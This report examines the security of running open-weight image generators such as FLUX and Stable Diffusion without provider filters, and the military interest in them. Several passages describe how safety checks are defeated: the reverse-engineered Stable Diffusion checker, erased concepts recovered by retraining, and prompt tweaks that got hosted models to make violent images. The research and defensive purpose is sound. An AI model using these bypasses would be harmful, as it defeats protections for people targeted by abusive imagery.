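# Security risks of running open text-to-image models without provider filtering, and what they mean for armed forces

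## How open text-to-image models work and where filters sit

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many people use these models through a hosted service, which runs the model on the provider's computers and sends back the picture. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a network learns in training. Users who run a model on their own computer avoid the provider's restrictions, but they also become responsible for choosing the files, installing security fixes and keeping bad components off their network. Raphael Meier of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, argued in March 2025 that freedom from a provider's restrictions attracts armed forces and that the software around the models opens new ways into their networks.

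The history of open text-to-image models starts with Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The best-known image models of that year, DALL-E and Midjourney, ran only on their makers' servers. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway built Stable Diffusion with computing time from Stability AI, and published the weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it gained more than ten million users within two months, and that most published attacks and defences use it as their test case. Much of what researchers know about the security of open image models therefore comes from Stable Diffusion, and it is somewhat uncertain how well those findings apply to newer models.

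### One prompt, from text to picture

Suppose a user types "a grey armoured vehicle at the edge of a snowy wood". A text encoder splits the prompt into short pieces and converts them into a list of vectors, written $c$ below. For this step, the first Stable Diffusion versions used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

Latent diffusion models generate an image in compressed form, as a small array of numbers called the latent. A separate network, the autoencoder, has learned to compress images into latents and expand them again. In early Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, takes 786,432 numbers, while its latent takes 16,384, or 48 times fewer. This compression is a large part of why the model fits on a home computer.

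The main network, the denoiser, learns by repairing damage. In training, a program takes the latent $z_0$ of a real picture and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to $T$ (pure noise), and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ increases. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, estimates the noise from the noisy latent, the level $t$ and the caption. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between the estimated and actual noise.

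To generate a picture, the program runs this backwards. It starts from pure noise $z_T$ and at each step asks the denoiser for two guesses, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. It then combines them, in the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe as classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

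The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $w$, a number above 1 that the user can set, exaggerates it. A higher $w$ ties the picture more tightly to the words. The program then removes a little of the estimated noise. In the standard version of the method the step is

$$z_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\tilde\epsilon\right)+\sigma_t n$$

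where $z_t$ is the current latent and $z_{t-1}$ the slightly cleaner one. The number $\alpha_t$, just below 1, fixes how much noise separates the two levels, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to $t$. The last term adds back a small amount of fresh random noise $n$, of size $\sigma_t$. (Many practical samplers leave that term out and take fewer, longer steps.) After the final step the decoder half of the autoencoder expands $z_0$ into the finished image.

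Current models follow the same outline with different components. Since Stable Diffusion 3, many have used a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, as the denoiser. They also use a method called rectified flow, in which the network predicts a direction $v_\theta$ from picture to noise, so that a step of length $\Delta$ is $z_{t-\Delta}=z_t-\Delta\,v_\theta(z_t,c,t)$. FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs, replaced CLIP with the language model Mistral Small, according to a University of Virginia guide, and handles long prompts better as a result. Developers have also cut the number of steps. In the published timings for the company's newer FLUX 3 Image Klein, the base version takes 50 steps, and a version trained to imitate it in fewer steps takes 16.

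These calculations don't check whether a picture is allowed. A filter therefore has to be either a separate program that runs before or after the loop, or a change the developer made earlier to the weights $\theta$ or the training pictures.

### What an open-weight release contains

A release is a set of folders. The repository for Qwen-Image, an image model developed by Qwen at the Chinese company Alibaba, has one folder each for the text encoder, the tokenizer (which splits up the prompt), the transformer, the autoencoder and the scheduler, which holds the settings for the denoising steps. The repository totals 57.7 gigabytes. Other releases include more. In *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), Black Forest Labs announced a package with a base model for further training, a faster 16-step model, several compressed versions and example code for running them.

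Most such releases are not open source in the strict sense, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release typically supplies the parameters and the code for running them. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) lists no data sources or training code for FLUX.2 [dev], the larger open model that Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, and it lists a licence that the Initiative has not approved.

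The missing training data is a security problem because someone who downloads the weights can copy, run and alter them, but cannot repeat the training to check what went into it. The Open Source Initiative points out that auditors without the training code or intermediate versions of the model have little chance of finding out when a fault entered it.

Licences vary even within one developer's range. The first Qwen-Image came out in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence (Willison, *Qwen-Image*, 2025). Its successor, Qwen-Image-2.1, has a research licence, and commercial users need separate permission, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026). The free terms in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* cover only "non-commercial and non-production use", so an organisation planning to put a model into routine service would need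 to read them closely.

### Which models people run, and on what

The table lists the main open-weight model families as of late 2026. Sizes count the parameters of the image generator; the text encoder often adds more.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | FLUX Kommunity License |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Black Forest Labs | November 2025 | 32 billion | Non-commercial |
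| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | September 2026 | 7 billion | Research |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | August 2025 | 20 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | September 2025 | 80 billion | Tencent's own |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Nvidia | November 2026 | 30 billion | Research |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stability AI | October 2024 | 8 billion | Stability AI Community License |

Krea 2 (12.9 billion parameters), Alibaba's Z-Image-Turbo and Zhipu's GLM-Image also belong on the list. In May, lmlearning.cn's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026) ranked the last two among the best models under permissive licences. *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Nvidia's model builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, whereas most open-weight models in wide use still work by diffusion.

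These companies do not always release their strongest models for download. Black Forest Labs announced its newest model on 3 December in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) and offers it as a hosted service. It also sells companies licences to run FLUX weights on their own infrastructure. A well-funded customer may therefore be able to run a model itself that the public cannot download.

Hardware is a smaller obstacle than it was. The limit is graphics memory. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so the 5.6 billion parameters of FLUX 3 Image Klein need 11.2 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves that. Black Forest Labs reports that a version compressed this way runs on consumer cards with 8 gigabytes of memory, and that the 16-step version makes a one-megapixel image in under nine seconds on a mid-range RTX 4070. According to *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model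 beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026), Qwen-Image-2.1 needs less than 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. The full FLUX.2 [dev] still needs an H100-class data-centre processor, and HunyuanImage 3.0 also needs data-centre hardware.

One workaround for smaller machines generates the image locally but sends the prompt to an outside server. In Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2 dev*, the sample code for an RTX 4090 runs a compressed image generator on the user's graphics card and sends the prompt to a text encoder on the servers of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

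### The parts that users add

Much of the appeal of a self-run model comes from what other people have built for it. A checkpoint is a file that holds a model's trained parameters. The original developer publishes the first one, and hobbyists and companies then train it further on their own pictures and share the result as a new checkpoint. An adapter, usually a LoRA, is a much smaller file that changes a checkpoint's behaviour when the two are loaded together. A single hobbyist can make one from a modest set of pictures to teach a model a particular face, vehicle or drawing style. Training tools such as Ostris's AI Toolkit supported adapters for FLUX 3 Image Klein from the day of its release.

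Text prompts are an imprecise way to specify where things should go in an image. ControlNet, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, adds a second network that takes an outline, a depth map or a body pose as input and steers the denoiser to follow it. Training such add-ons takes more data and computing than training an ordinary adapter, so many of them come from research groups and companies.

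Running these files together requires other software. Programmers usually use Diffusers, a Python library from Hugging Face. Other users prefer a graphical interface such as ComfyUI, where they connect boxes for each step (load a checkpoint, apply an adapter, denoise, decode) into a workflow they can save and share. Extensions called custom nodes add new boxes to ComfyUI. Volunteers and small companies write most of these extensions, which run as ordinary Python code with the same access as the interface. Checkpoints, adapters and ControlNet files should in principle contain only numbers, but interfaces and custom nodes are programs, so installing one means trusting its author with the machine.

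Some models have far more of these add-ons than others. Hugging Face listed 16 adapters and 19 further-trained versions for FLUX.2 [dev] when the model had about 223,000 downloads a month. Second Talent, a recruitment company and so a weak source on this subject, says Stable Diffusion 3.5 and its 2023 predecessor SDXL have the largest selection of adapters and ControlNet add-ons. If so, users would have a reason to stay with older models even though newer ones make better pictures.

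### Hosted and self-run, step by step

A provider can place a filter at four points: the training data, the weights, the prompt and the output. The first two take effect before release, and their effects are part of the model that users download. The other two are programs that work only if someone runs them.

| Step | Hosted service | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes forbidden pictures | The user inherits the same choice |
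| Weights | The developer trains the model away from forbidden content | The user inherits this, and can train further or load an adapter |
| Prompt | The provider checks text and uploaded pictures | A check runs only if the user installs it and leaves it on |
| Output | The provider checks each picture before delivery | As for the prompt |
| Software | The provider selects and updates it | The user selects and updates it |

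Black Forest Labs says it removes several categories of sexual material from its training data and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to take out known images of child abuse. It says it then trains the model further to suppress certain concepts. On the hosted FLUX.2 service, according to the company, several filters intercept prompts, uploaded pictures and outputs, some of them supplied by Hive and Microsoft. Business customers can adjust the filter for gore. For the earlier FLUX.1 Kontext service, the company said customers could not adjust or remove the filters against child abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate pictures.

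Black Forest Labs also supplies filters for the downloadable FLUX.2 [dev], and the licence requires users to run them or review the images by hand. Enforcement is limited. The company says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they comply. This requirement also moves the model further from open source in the strict sense, which allows use for any purpose. The small FLUX.2 [klein] 4B is released under Apache 2.0, which has no such requirement. Its model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists unacceptable uses but states that nothing in the card restricts the licence.

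When something goes wrong, a hosted provider can ban an account, tighten a filter or replace the model for everybody on the same day. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that users can run an open-weight model without the developer's oversight, and that nobody can fully withdraw the copies after a flaw is discovered. Similarly, when a developer fixes a security hole in an interface or extension used with the model, the fix protects only the users who install it.

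## What provider filtering does and what is lost without it

A provider's filter enforces rules about acceptable pictures, and those rules can be odd. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in tests by the Guardian, image tools from OpenAI, Google and xAI often removed a Muslim woman's hijab from a simulated portrait on request, yet refused some requests to remove a dress. Better image recognition would probably not have changed this, since the companies seem to have written their rules with nudity in mind. Some providers also restrict military subjects.

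Even with sensible rules, a filter lets some forbidden pictures through and blocks some harmless ones. Researchers usually report recall, the share of forbidden pictures that the filter blocks, and precision, the share of blocked pictures that are forbidden. If users generate 100 forbidden pictures among many harmless ones, and the filter blocks 80 pictures, of which 60 are forbidden, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Most filters have a threshold that the operator can adjust, and a setting that blocks more forbidden pictures generally blocks more harmless ones.

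### Cleaning the training pictures

Filtering can start with the training data. A classifier scores each picture for how likely it is to be explicit, and the developer discards every picture above a chosen score.

These scores are rough. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) needed explicit examples for *DiffGuard*, a prompt filter from the French engineering school CentraleSupélec and the defence company Thales. They used LAION, the public collection of captioned web pictures from which Stable Diffusion's developers took their training data. In it, 36 million rows scored above 0.9, but so many were false alarms that the team kept only those with a score of exactly 1. After it removed duplicates, 575,000 remained.

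Filtering training data also removes harmless images that the filter flags by mistake. Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, so strictly that it lost many ordinary pictures of people. It loosened the filter for version 2.1 two weeks later.

*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando et al., 2022) argues that careful selection of training pictures is likely to prevent much more misuse than any check on the output. Selection also suits open weights because users can't switch it off, although they can train the missing material back in. It works better for some harms than for others. A model can combine things it learned separately, so one trained on ordinary pictures of fires and hospitals can produce a burning hospital. A developer can hardly remove every fire and hospital from the training data, and the resulting picture becomes a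 deception only when someone publishes it as a photograph of a real event.

### Checking the prompt

The simplest prompt filter uses a blocklist and rejects any prompt that contains a listed word. El Khader and colleagues found no public documentation of Midjourney's filter, but they mention suggestions that it blocks words such as "blood" and "breast". A list like that would also block requests for a blood drive poster or a picture of roast chicken breast, and would miss a violent scene described in other words.

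A prompt classifier estimates the probability that a whole prompt is unsafe, and the service refuses the request if that probability is above a set value. El Khader and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models, of 67 to 125 million parameters, for this task on about 250,000 prompts. About 40% of the prompts were unsafe, including scene descriptions from IMDb's film guides for parents and abusive comments from Wikipedia. The team chose to classify text partly because they expected a short prompt to need less computing than an image. Checking the prompt also lets the service refuse a request before generating an image. But a prompt filter doesn't examine the image, so it can't catch an unsafe one generated from a harmless prompt.

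Older prompt filters often compare a prompt with one forbidden concept at a time, which makes the result sensitive to wording. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) proposes comparing the prompt with whole sets of harmful and harmless concepts. CLIP, the network that matches text with pictures, turns the prompt into a vector $h$, and a small added network $g$ maps it to a vector $z=g(h)$. Training adjusts $g$ to arrange these vectors so that safety is easier to judge. CLIP is unchanged, so the method adds little computation and fits into existing systems.

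### Erasing concepts from the weights

A developer can also change the model so that it no longer produces a forbidden subject when a prompt names it. In one well-known method, which researchers at Northeastern University and MIT published in 2023, the developer supplies only the name of the concept. The method builds on classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the denoiser's noise estimates with and without the prompt. For the forbidden concept $c$, it trains new weights $\theta$ to push in the opposite direction:

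$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\approx\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\eta$ sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the concept, and the bracketed term is the difference that the concept's name makes to the original model's output. After this training, a prompt containing that name steers the image away from it. The training may also worsen images of related concepts, and an indirect description may still produce the forbidden concept.

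Restrictions of this kind can be bypassed, and they do not reliably survive later training. Researchers at New York University tested several erasure methods in 2023 and recovered supposedly erased concepts from every one without changing the model's weights. The methods had apparently cut the link between a word and a concept but left much of the concept in place. In 2024 a group at MIT found that further training on harmless, unrelated pictures can bring an erased concept back. An organisation that adapts a model to its own vehicles or buildings could therefore weaken the developer's restrictions without meaning to.

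### The checker shipped with early Stable Diffusion

An output classifier examines the finished picture. The best-known example came with the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Its developers published the code without documentation, so most of what the public knows about it comes from outsiders such as Rando and colleagues, who worked out how it operates.

CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector $e$ of 768 numbers. The checker holds 17 fixed vectors $u_1,\dots,u_{17}$, each of them CLIP's embedding of a forbidden word or phrase, and a threshold $\tau_i$ for each. It measures how closely the picture's vector lines up with each fixed one:

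$$\cos(e,u_i)=\frac{e\cdot u_i}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The checker blocks the picture if, for at least one $i$,

$$\cos(e,u_i)-\tau_i+a>0$$

The number $a$ is normally 0. Three further vectors, each with its own threshold, stand for depictions of children, and when a picture exceeds any of those thresholds $a$ becomes 0.01, which makes the checker slightly stricter. (This follows the code that Hugging Face published. The pseudocode in the paper by Rando and colleagues has the two values of $a$ the wrong way round.)

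The 17 thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. The concept "nude" has a threshold of 0.19, so a picture with a similarity of 0.185 to it scores −0.005 and passes. If the picture also matches one of the three child-related concepts, its score rises to 0.005 and the user gets a black image.

The developers released the vectors but not the words behind them, to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through the same version of CLIP, which took around a minute on one graphics card, and looked for matching vectors. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. The checker had no concepts for violence, gore or real people in invented situations. The child-related concepts only tightened the sexual thresholds, so violent pictures of children passed too.

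The checker also made mistakes in detecting the sexual content it was meant to stop. The vector $e$ summarises the whole picture, so an explicit detail in a crowded scene may not raise the similarity enough. The checker also blocked images that were not explicit. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although none was sexually explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The difference arose because CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw".

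On a user's own machine a check like this is optional, because whoever controls the computer decides which programs run on it.

### How often models produce unsafe pictures, and how often filters catch them

The most detailed early measurement is *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), in which Qu, Shen and colleagues tested four open models: Stable Diffusion, its predecessor Latent Diffusion, DALL-E mini and an open replica of DALL-E 2. They removed the local safety filter, so the results describe the models alone. As prompts, they used 500 posts from the forum 4chan, about 400 prompts from Lexica (a search site for generated pictures), 30 prompts built from a template and 500 ordinary photo captions. They generated 17,208 pictures and used their own classifier to sort them into safe pictures and five unsafe categories (sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political).

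The classifier marked 14.56% of all pictures as unsafe. Stable Diffusion had the highest share, at 18.92%, and the DALL-E 2 replica the lowest, at 7.16%. These averages depend on the mix of prompts, and the team had picked about two-thirds of them because they were likely to produce unsafe pictures. *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes* (Qu, 2023), the lead author's summary, gives a more useful breakdown, in which between 15.83% and 50.56% of pictures were unsafe with harmful prompts and 0.5% with the ordinary captions. An office that makes training slides with an unfiltered model should expect a rate closer to the second figure, which is still one unsafe picture in 200.

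Qu and colleagues also measured how well existing filters detected the unsafe pictures, and El Khader and colleagues later compared their own filter with those results.

| Filter | What it examines | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | Picture | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Q16, a classifier built on CLIP | Picture | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Q16 with further training | Picture | 0.77 | 0.83 |
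| The classifier by Qu and colleagues | Picture | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| DiffGuard | Prompt | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The checker caught about half of the unsafe pictures, and about four in ten of the pictures it blocked were harmless. The recall figure slightly understates its performance because the test included violent, hateful and political pictures that it had no way to recognise. DiffGuard's lead in the table is not a like-for-like comparison, since it classified prompts while the others classified pictures, and an unsafe prompt does not always produce an unsafe picture.

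DiffGuard's results also depend a lot on how the operator sets it up. The version in the table, which has 82 million parameters, first strips capitals, numbers and punctuation from the prompt, and it wrongly blocked 4.5% of harmless prompts. A version of the same size that skipped this cleaning in both training and use wrongly blocked 24.5%. On a second set of 600 prompts, which included some from research on evading filters, the version with cleaning blocked no harmless prompts but missed 20.1% of the unsafe ones. The version without it missed only 2.1% of the unsafe prompts but blocked more than half of the harmless ones.

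Old classifiers are less effective at filtering images from newer models. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, tested several popular classifiers on about 1,300 hand-labelled images from hosted models. The figures below are for nudity, with precision first and recall second.

| Classifier | OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 | Google's Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
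| CLIP-NSFW | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.28 / 0.77 |
| Q16-CLIP | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| InternVL2 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.91 |

NudeNet, a free detector used in many earlier studies, missed 95% of the violations from Nano Banana 2. InternVL2, a general model that reads text and pictures, found nearly all of them, but about seven in ten of the images it flagged were not violations. Gemini did best overall after the researchers gave it written criteria and a threshold tuned against human labels. The test was hard because the hosted services had already filtered out the obvious cases. A classifier would probably score better on the raw output of a self-run model, which would also include many easy cases.

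Human annotators also disagreed about what should count as harmful in categories other than nudity. On 433 DALL-E 3 pictures covering hate, self-harm, suicide and graphic violence, their agreement was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini's precision on these pictures was 0.49 and its recall was 0.69. Some of that error comes from unclear definitions, which a better classifier would not fix.

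An organisation that runs an open model can install its own filters, much as the researchers did in one experiment. They ran FLUX.2 [klein] 9B on their own test system and attached OpenAI's moderation service to it. At a lax threshold, two automated attack programs got forbidden pictures through in 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts. When the researchers tightened the threshold on the output and left the image model unchanged, both rates fell to 0%.

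### The case against unfiltered models, and the case for openness

Sexual abuse imagery is the gravest public harm. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and about 67,000 in 2024. The totals do not separate hosted from self-run models, so they don't show how many of these cases a filter would have prevented.

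Harassment also takes less effort. Qu and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion, combined with three image-editing methods, could merge a known hateful symbol with a chosen person or group. They judged 24% of the results good enough to use in an attack without further editing. People already make such pictures by hand, so the main change is in volume, because someone with a list of targets no longer has to edit each picture.

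Deceptive uses are harder to count. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) concludes that generative AI is accelerating the pollution of public information and helping to erode trust in political institutions, and it lists influence operations among the misuses of AI. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines the growing risk that open-source AI spreads among malicious non-State actors and why policy has not yet kept pace.

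These concerns also apply to other kinds of AI. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a research project with two case studies, one on autonomous weapons and one on open-source language models. It also warns that different uses need different amounts of computing power, data, skill and money, so findings from those two cases may not apply to image generation. For image generation, these requirements are already low, since a recent model runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

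Defenders of open release reply that hosted filters also fail. Kharlapenko and colleagues got image models from OpenAI and Google to produce forbidden pictures with up to 13% of the prompts they tried. But a hosted provider can respond when its filters fail. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard reported that a small change to a widely known prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. OpenAI added safeguards after the BBC covered the findings, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). The new safeguards reached every ChatGPT user at once, though Mindgard's researchers then found other ways around them.

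The main arguments for openness are that it allows outside scrutiny, speeds progress and makes control less concentrated. IAPS's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a summary of a paper led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, weighs these benefits against a growing potential for misuse. The Stable Diffusion checker is a good example of the value of scrutiny. Because its code and vectors were public, Rando and colleagues could show that it ignored violence. They could not test DALL-E's filter in the same way, because OpenAI had described it only in outline, and they note the worry that such secrecy can hide censorship. They also wanted developers to publish each filter's known failures, much as software companies publish security flaws.

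Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that open-source technology "doesn't inherently have more vulnerabilities than closed-source software" (quoted in Banerjee, *Open Source AI Is Giving Rise To National Security Nightmares*). That is a fair point about the security of code, but it does not settle whether the public should have unfiltered weights.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* takes the middle position that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. This test is hard to meet for image models, because users may leave out prompt and output checks, and concepts erased from the model may return. Developers are left mostly with the choice of training pictures, which does little to prevent deception. Older unfiltered models will stay in circulation regardless, so the harm from a new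 release is the difference between what it makes possible and what people can already do. That difference is smaller for crude harassment than for convincing fake photographs.

Online platforms can also check pictures from any model, including a self-run one, but only once someone tries to post them. Qu told the German science news service idw that strict regulation makes sense for keeping harmful images from spreading widely on mainstream platforms.

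### Content control and system security

None of these filters would stop a malicious file or extension, because they check only prompts and images. Malicious code in a checkpoint can run while the file is loading, before anyone has typed a prompt, and a malicious custom node can copy documents off the computer while the model generates harmless images. If someone has tampered with a model so that harmless prompts produce unsafe images, an output filter might catch some of those images, but it would not detect the tampering.

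Conversely, a scanner that looks for hidden code in a model file would pass a checkpoint that somebody had trained to make forbidden pictures, as long as the file contained no such code. Content control limits what users can make and system security protects them from other people, so an army that has good reasons to drop content control still needs system security.

A hosted service combines content filtering with security work, so the difference between them is easy to overlook. The provider chooses and patches the model files and software, so its customers normally never load a checkpoint from an unknown source. It also decides who may open an account and what each account may do, and it can keep logs for tracing incidents. It is hard to judge from outside how well a given provider does this work, but the provider is responsible for it.

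An organisation that runs its own model has to do its own security work. It has to follow security notices for the interface, every extension and the libraries they depend on, and install updates before an attacker exploits a flaw. It must also decide who can reach the image generator over the network, and remove access when people change jobs. It needs to log which files it loaded and who ran what, or it will have little evidence for investigating a break-in. Before anyone loads a new checkpoint, adapter or custom node, a person with the right skills should find out who made it, check it in isolation and record the exact version, because the next version may contain different code.

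## Why armed forces want open image models

An army would take on that security work only if a self-run model offered something it could not get from a provider. Meier (2025) argues in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* that it does. Meier wrote the report at armasuisse's Cyber-Defence Campus to introduce military readers to the subject, using selected research and case studies. It ends with recommendations but does not record any armed force putting an image generator into service.

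### Meier's argument

Meier describes two military functions that pictures have served since the First World War. Some pictures are the output of a sensor, such as a reconnaissance photograph of enemy trenches. Others influence people, and Meier includes both propaganda and training material in this group. Meier expects image generators to have a substantial effect on pictures that influence people, but expects their use for sensor images to be limited mostly to making practice pictures for the software that analyses them. Anyone who can write a prompt can make a picture to suit a particular message, and a program can repeat the process in bulk without a photographer, a set or good light.

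Somebody still has to look through the results and discard the bad ones. Meier found in 2025 that convincing photographs, apart from portraits, were hard to produce and took a lot of trial and error. Software could check whether a picture contained a person, but not reliably whether it looked real or suited its purpose. Much of what the report predicts about masses of synthetic pictures therefore depends on automating those last two checks.

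Meier considers open image models "particularly suitable for military actors" because their makers place fewer restrictions on them, such as prompt filters. An active online community keeps developing them, and graphical interfaces make them usable for people without technical training. But attackers can get in through the algorithm, the model file or the interface. The criminal group NullBulge, for example, used a malicious extension for the ComfyUI interface. Meier thinks the range of tools and suppliers makes such weaknesses very hard to avoid, and advises armed forces to weigh the benefits against the security risk and to compartmentalise the systems they install.

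Elsewhere Meier writes that open models have "no filters and no restrictions" on content. That is roughly true of an early Stable Diffusion with its safety checker removed, but too strong for newer releases, which have some restrictions built into their weights. Meier's closing recommendations are also more cautious than the paragraph on open models. They cover monitoring new models, detecting generated pictures, preparing for influence operations, and educating troops and analysts. Only one involves armed forces generating pictures themselves, to test their own defences.

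### Exercises, communications and deception

For exercises, Meier suggests generating pictures of aircraft to train air-defence crews and invented media posts to train intelligence analysts. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has launched InfoRange, a simulator of the information environment that "supposedly incorporates generative AI". Meier gives no measurement of whether trainees learn more this way. A few flawed pictures would do little harm in a simulated social media feed, but they could mislead trainees learning to recognise vehicles, because image generators sometimes give a military vehicle the wrong number of axles and trainees use the wheels to tell types apart. Meier also cites critics who worry that wargame players will trust AI too much, especially where it replaces human decisions.

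Generating pictures for public communications saves the cost of photographers, equipment and actors. However, US rules restrict the use of realistic pictures. Under the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), press officers may publish generated pictures if they label them, and they must label realistic ones as photo illustrations. They must rework any picture that people could mistake for a photograph without the label. According to the instruction, the public may find even a properly labelled picture less credible.

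Some research supports that warning, but it mostly concerns news articles and official messages, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures. Meier cites one study in which readers trusted AI-generated news less even when they rated it as comparably accurate and fair. In a study of crisis communication with university students, however, disclosing the source made no significant difference. A force that follows the US rules mainly needs images that are clearly illustrations, and a filtered hosted service can probably make most of them.

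Deception gives an army a better reason to avoid a provider. Armies have long built dummy tanks and mock airbases for enemy reconnaissance to find, and a generated picture could sometimes deceive the enemy without a dummy. *Synthetic Image Generation in Cyber Influence Operations* (Mathys, Willi et al., 2024), which Meier co-wrote, tests this in hypothetical scenarios. In one, a state wants its enemy to be unsure how many HIMARS rocket launchers it has and where they are. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on photographs of the launcher from the internet and guided the results with outlines taken from real photographs. They generated 16 pictures for each prompt and kept the best.

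The chosen launcher pictures looked real at first glance, but close inspection revealed clear faults, such as irregular tyre treads, so they would not have deceived a capable enemy. For a second scenario, the team painted tanks and soldiers into real photographs of the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv, as a foreign intelligence service might do to make its enemy waste ammunition and hit civilian buildings. Mathys and colleagues expected even skilled attackers to depend on open models, because training one from scratch takes too much expertise and hardware. The experiment shows what a small team could make with early-2024 tools.

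Ordinary viewers often cannot tell real pictures from synthetic ones. Meier cites one experiment in which participants wrongly classified 38.7% of pictures as real or synthetic, and another in which 1,276 people got about half wrong, no better than guessing. Trained analysts with time to zoom in would presumably do better, so Meier also considers tactics that depend on quantity, such as flooding the public channels an opponent's analysts watch, or burying a leaked photograph that gives away the position of an air-defence system.

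### Training software to recognise vehicles

Synthetic training data is the best-measured use. An army may want a detector, a program that draws a box around each vehicle in a picture and names its type, but have few photographs of some types. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested whether an open-weight image model could supply the missing training images. They chose 15 types of vehicle, including the Leopard and T90 tanks, the Boxer and BTR-80 personnel carriers, the M109 howitzer and two military trucks, and limited themselves to either 8 or 24 real photographs of each.

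Their base model was FLUX.1 [dev], an earlier open-weight model from Black Forest Labs. It could draw a generic armoured vehicle but not reliably a particular type, so they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each type. A LoRA leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. The rank $r$ determines the size of the addition, and $\alpha$ determines its strength. The team set both to 32. Training adjusts only the numbers in $A$ and $B$. For a square matrix 3,072 numbers wide, they have about 197,000 in total, or 2% of the 9.4 million in $W$.

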